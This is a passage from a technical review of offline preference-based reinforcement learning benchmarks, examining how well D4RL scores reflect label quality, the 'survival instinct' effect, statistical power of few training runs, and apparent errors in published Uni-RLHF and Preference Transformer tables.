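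Kim, Lee and colleagues also simulated their 30 users. Each user rated 50 or 100 clips "good" or "bad", and in some tests the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings. Policies for three or five groups of users generally satisfied them better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

PREC doesn't need users to rate the same clips, so it would suit crowdsourced data better than Crowd-PrefRL, but it still needs to know which user gave each label. If Uni-RLHF's work were split evenly, each worker would answer about 20 queries per dataset, fewer than the 50 ratings that PREC's simulated users gave. If each worker labelled only a few datasets, each would give enough answers to look for groups of workers, provided the project recorded who answered what.

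## How much can the benchmark scores show about the labels?

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that the labels used to train the policy were good. On many D4RL datasets, an offline algorithm does well even when its reward is meaningless. The benchmark also scores every policy by the task reward, so a policy that follows human preferences loses points where those preferences conflict with that reward. Most groups train each policy only three to eight times, which is too few to detect the differences that better labels are likely to make.

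### Training without a real reward

Shin and colleagues wanted to know which D4RL tasks need a reward at all. They trained a policy on each dataset with the task reward, then replaced every reward with the dataset's average, and then with zero. The table shows returns over three runs of advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. The last column is the loss from giving up the task reward:

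$$\text{loss} = 100 \times \frac{\max(G - \max(A, Z, R),\ 0)}{|G|}$$

Here $G$, $A$ and $Z$ are the returns with the task reward, the average reward and zero reward, and $R$ is the return of a random policy.

| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | Task reward | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow ring, random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.9 |
| **Flow merge, random** | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 27.0 |
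| **Maze2D umaze** | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 45.9 |
| **Maze2D medium** | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 66.7 |
| **HalfCheetah random** | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 539.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −286 | 3,830 | 3,935 | 4,138 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium | −286 | 3,898 | 3,984 | 4,096 | 2.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | −286 | 561 | 402 | 670 | 16.3 |
| HalfCheetah expert | −286 | 493 | 511 | 468 | 0.0 |
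| Hopper random | 18 | 29 | 130 | 123 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 18 | 955 | 1,127 | 1,046 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium | 18 | 964 | 1,193 | 1,152 | 0.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 18 | 587 | 616 | 623 | 1.2 |
| Hopper expert | 18 | 428 | 617 | 572 | 0.0 |
| **Kitchen complete** | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Kitchen mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7 |
| Kitchen partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

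They set the threshold at 25% and kept the five datasets in bold for their reward-learning experiments. The clearest cases are the two Maze2D datasets, which record a ball travelling to random places in a maze. A policy that imitates these recordings wanders, because only the reward identifies the goal.

None of the released label sets contains human comparisons for any of the five. Eight of the other datasets in the table have human labels, and the loss is below 17% on all eight.

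The filter is rough, though. HalfCheetah random passes only because the formula divides by a return close to zero. The actual loss is 59 points, about 1% of the distance between a random policy and one trained on the medium recordings. The 16.7% for Kitchen mixed can't be right, because the average reward did better than the task reward there, so the loss should be zero.

AWR also learned little on some datasets, whichever reward it used. Its best Hopper policy returned 1,193, compared with 3,234 for D4RL's Hopper expert, and AWR did worse on expert recordings than on medium ones. If an algorithm can't make use of a good reward, removing that reward won't lower its return. On Hopper medium-replay, AWR's return with the task reward is a normalised score of about 33, while IQL reached 83 and 97 in the two main studies of human labels. The reward may therefore matter much more for IQL than this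 table suggests.

A constant reward also affects learning on Hopper. An episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards the robot for every step it stays up. Giving every step the average reward scored higher than giving every step zero on all five Hopper datasets. Preference labels don't determine this constant, so part of a reward model's Hopper score could come from its output range or from the rescaling step, and researchers might mistakenly credit the labels for it.

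### The survival instinct

Offline reinforcement learning can produce a good policy even when the reward is the opposite of the right one. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained Hopper policies on three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the negated task reward. These policies often did much better than imitation, sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward, and kept the robot upright for longer. They report the same effect for several algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on dozens of datasets from D4RL and Meta-World.

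They attribute this to both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the recordings don't show. Over a long episode, this favours policies that stay within recorded behaviour. The recordings are usually biased towards sensible behaviour, because people collect them with competent policies or stop recording when something goes wrong.

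They illustrate this with a grid world that contains a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. A recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and every recorded reward is set to zero. The algorithm assigns the worst reward, −1, to every step the recordings don't cover. A path that ends in lava after 30 steps is then worth −70, while a path to the key covers all 100 steps and is worth 0. The algorithm therefore heads for the key, even though its data contains no reward for reaching it. In the experiment, all three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which solved the task, while plain imitation failed.

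Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and the cost $c$ is 1 for any action that the recordings never contain in that state and 0 otherwise. If every policy that meets the constraint is nearly optimal, the algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy whichever reward it maximises. This holds for any reward when an optimal policy made the recordings. IQL and CQL aren't among the algorithms named as covered by the proof, so the evidence for those two is experimental.

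This helps people who want a working robot from imperfect labels, but it makes labels harder to compare, because a good score may come from the recordings. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how much of the score the data alone can provide. They also warn that the bias can go the other way, so that even the right reward won't lead to the right behaviour.

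With a zero reward, IQL estimates every value as zero and gives every recorded action the weight $e^0 = 1$, so the policy just imitates the data. Luu et al. ran this control on Walker2d medium-expert, and it scored 100.7. Kim et al. and Yuan et al. tested ten combinations of reward model and labels on the same dataset with IQL, and all scored between 108 and 111. The combinations differed in the network, in who gave the labels and in whether there were 100 labels or 2,000. Having a reward therefore added at most about ten points on this dataset, and the gain was nearly the same for all ten combinations.

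### Which datasets can separate good labels from bad ones?

Few of the published studies include the control that Li and colleagues recommend. The next best evidence is how much IQL's score changes with the reward. The table combines the average scores from experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, rounded to whole points.

| Dataset | Task reward | Range over learned rewards | Can it separate labels? |
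|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108–112 | 108–110 | no |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 95 | 91–93 | no |
| HalfCheetah medium | 48 | 43–47 | barely |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 44 | 38–43 | barely |
| Door expert | 107 | 105–106 | no |
| Door and hammer, human and cloned | 2–3 | 0–7 | no, even the task reward fails |
| AntMaze medium (both) | 66–74 | 4–74 | only the worst reward models stand out |
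| AntMaze large (both) | 30–49 | 0–50 | possibly |
| Robosuite can, six operators | 56 | 31–59 | possibly |
| Hopper medium-replay | 83–97 | 12–94 | possibly |

A dataset with a narrow range of scores can't be used to compare labels, but a wide range shows only that the reward affects the score, because differences in code and luck between runs also widen it, as they did on Hopper medium-replay. Outside D4RL, human and scripted labels led to scores that differed by much more than the spread between runs on both the left-turn driving task and the Atari game Breakout. Maze2D would be a good addition if someone collected comparisons for it.

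For Atari, Yuan and colleagues likewise used recordings from the middle of training, because good imitation is enough to do well on the expert ones without a learned reward. But they kept the expert datasets for the simulated hand, which supply most of their average score on those tasks.

### Scoring human labels by the task reward

Suppose people prefer a Walker2d robot that walks upright at 3 metres per second to one that runs bent over at 4. If the task reward at each step is the speed plus 1 for staying up, the upright robot earns 4,000 points in a 1,000-step episode and the bent-over one earns 5,000. A policy that learned exactly what people wanted would score 20% lower than the bent-over robot.

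Scripted labels come from the same function as the score, but human labels may reflect a different goal. When the two lead to equal scores, the human labels may therefore be better than the score suggests. When human labels lead to a lower score, the score can't show how much of the gap comes from labeling errors and how much from a different goal.

Kim and colleagues defend the practice by saying that their annotators were experts, whose labels should reflect the goal that the benchmark measures. But they also argue that the task reward lacks some relevant information, which is why their scripted teacher does not account for a robot flipping or falling.

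Both claims can be true, because the scripted teacher's labels are based on only 100 steps while the score covers whole episodes. In AntMaze, the score measures only whether the ant reaches the goal, which is also what the annotators wanted. The defence is weakest when the labels concern how a robot moves. Annotators had to mark down a Walker2d robot that walks on one leg, but the task reward doesn't penalise this if the robot stays up and keeps its speed.

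The annotators' expertise can't justify the crowdsourced labels, although the workers followed rules that experts had written. Yuan and colleagues score their D4RL policies by the task reward without defending the choice. They also plot the learned rewards against the task reward on four locomotion datasets and report a strong correlation. This suggests the workers' goal was close to the benchmark's on those datasets. But a correlation with the task reward can't show whether the workers were right where their labels disagreed with it.

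Yuan and colleagues write that human feedback is most useful where only people understand what good behaviour is, such as in judging how human a walk looks. By that argument, the D4RL scores measure the value of human labels on tasks where they are needed least.

### Letting people judge the final behaviour

Kim and colleagues judged finished AntMaze policies themselves and preferred the ones from Preference Transformer. Each comparison used 40 trials, apparently five test runs from each of eight trained policies.

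Forty trials are enough to detect only a fairly large preference. If two policies were equally good, one of them would win at least 27 of the 40 trials about 4% of the time. The evaluators also skipped pairs in which both ants failed equally. If they skipped ten, the winner would need 21 of the remaining 30 for equally strong evidence. Runs of the same policy also resemble each other, so 40 trials from eight policies provide less information than 40 independent trials.

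The larger problem is that all the policies had learned from human labels, so the test compares reward models and can't show whether human labels produce behaviour that people like better than scripted labels do. On AntMaze, evaluators also have little to judge beyond whether the ant reaches the goal. A more useful test would use Hopper and Walker2d, where people care about gait, and compare policies trained on human labels with policies trained on scripted labels or the task reward. The evaluators should be outsiders who don't know how each policy was trained. A full locomotion episode lasts about 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, so 200 side-by-side comparisons would take a little over an hour to watch.

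However, human judging is harder to repeat than computing the task reward, which anyone can do for free. A new method would need new evaluators, who might be stricter or more lenient than the previous ones. The two measures are best used together, with human judging reserved for testing claims that the labels capture something the task reward misses.

### Three, five or eight runs

Yuan and colleagues trained each policy three times, both An and colleagues and Luu and colleagues five times, and Kim and colleagues eight times. For these numbers of runs, the middle columns of the table give the smallest gap between two methods that would be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test, for two sizes of standard deviation. The last column gives the range of true standard deviations consistent with a measured value of 10. All the figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.

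| Runs per method | Gap needed, spread of 5 | Gap needed, spread of 30 | True spread if the measured one is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 68 | 5 to 63 |
| 5 | 7 | 44 | 6 to 29 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 7 to 20 |

A standard deviation of 30 points is realistic for some datasets. In Kim and colleagues' eight runs on Hopper medium-expert with human labels, Preference Transformer beat the LSTM by 30 points, but the standard deviations were 34 and 36, so even that gap isn't statistically significant.

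AntMaze scores are steadier but still noisy. Kim and colleagues tested each policy on 100 trials. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, chance in those trials alone gives a standard deviation of 5 points. With IQL, the four learned rewards scored within about 12 points of each other on five of Yuan and colleagues' six AntMaze datasets, which is too close for three runs to separate reliably. The only clear gap is on the large maze with random destinations, where the Markovian model scored 49 with scripted labels and 22 with human ones.

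Averaging over many datasets reduces the noise. With human labels, the Markovian model leads the transformer by an average of 4 points across Yuan and colleagues' nine locomotion datasets, with a standard error of about 1 point. But that standard error is based on spreads measured from three runs, and the lead comes entirely from Hopper medium-replay.

More runs also won't show how much the result would change with different annotators or different pairs of clips, because all of a study's runs use the same labels. A researcher could test this by splitting Uni-RLHF's 2,000 labels per D4RL dataset into four sets of 500, training on each, and comparing the scores.

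### Errors in the published tables

Some of the Uni-RLHF scores are hard to believe. With the task reward, CQL scored −1.4, −0.3 and 0.3 on the expert recordings for the pen, door and hammer tasks. With rewards learned from labels, it scored between 103 and 138 on all three. A reader who looks only at the Adroit averages sees 2.1 for the task reward and 40 to 42 for learned rewards. Yuan and colleagues left these figures unchanged in the conference proceedings.

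Almost any reward should work on expert recordings, which explains the learned rewards' high scores but makes the correct reward's failure strange. The limit on the Markovian model's output can't be the whole explanation, because Yuan and colleagues describe no such limit for the transformer, which scored about as well.

The AntMaze scores with the task reward seem to come from four runs, although the paper gives three for every result. The average of three runs of 100 trials must be a multiple of one third, as IQL's scores for the transformer with scripted labels are (74.67, 59.67, 71.67 and so on). But every AntMaze score with the task reward, for all three algorithms, is a multiple of one quarter. One TD3BC entry is 0.25 ± 0.43, which is exactly what four runs give if there is one success in 400 trials.

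Yuan and colleagues took their algorithms from CORL, a public code library, and may have copied its published scores. If they did, those scores may have come from different settings than their own runs, which could cause a gap between the scores for the task reward and for learned rewards.

The printed averages help to locate the copying errors in the locomotion results, where TD3BC's task-reward scores for Walker2d repeat IQL's and one Hopper medium-replay score appears under two methods. Across the 15 columns of locomotion scores, 13 printed averages are within 0.2 points of the average of their rows, and the two exceptions are the columns with the repeated numbers:

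- **TD3BC with the task reward:** the rows average 76.05, but the paper prints 76.45. If only the Walker2d entries are wrong, the correct ones are about 1.2 points higher on average.
- **IQL with the transformer and scripted labels:** the rows average 70.5, but the paper prints 69.9. The correct score for Hopper medium-replay was probably about 59.

Neither correction would change a ranking. The comparisons between crowdsourced and scripted labels in these tables are more trustworthy than the claim that human labels match the task reward, because the crowdsourced and scripted scores both seem to come from Yuan and colleagues' own runs.

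Kim and colleagues' tables have fewer problems. Their AntMaze averages with human labels are all multiples of one eighth, as expected from eight runs of 100 trials. But two of their standard deviations with scripted labels are implausibly small. The LSTM scored 72.33 ± 0.01 on Hopper medium-replay, where the other standard deviations range from 4 to 41. The Markovian model scored 59.0 ± 1.1 on the six-operator can task, where chance alone should give a standard deviation of about 7 in 50 trials. These may be misprints, and the averages may still be right, but neither standard deviation is a sound basis for judging whether a difference is significant.
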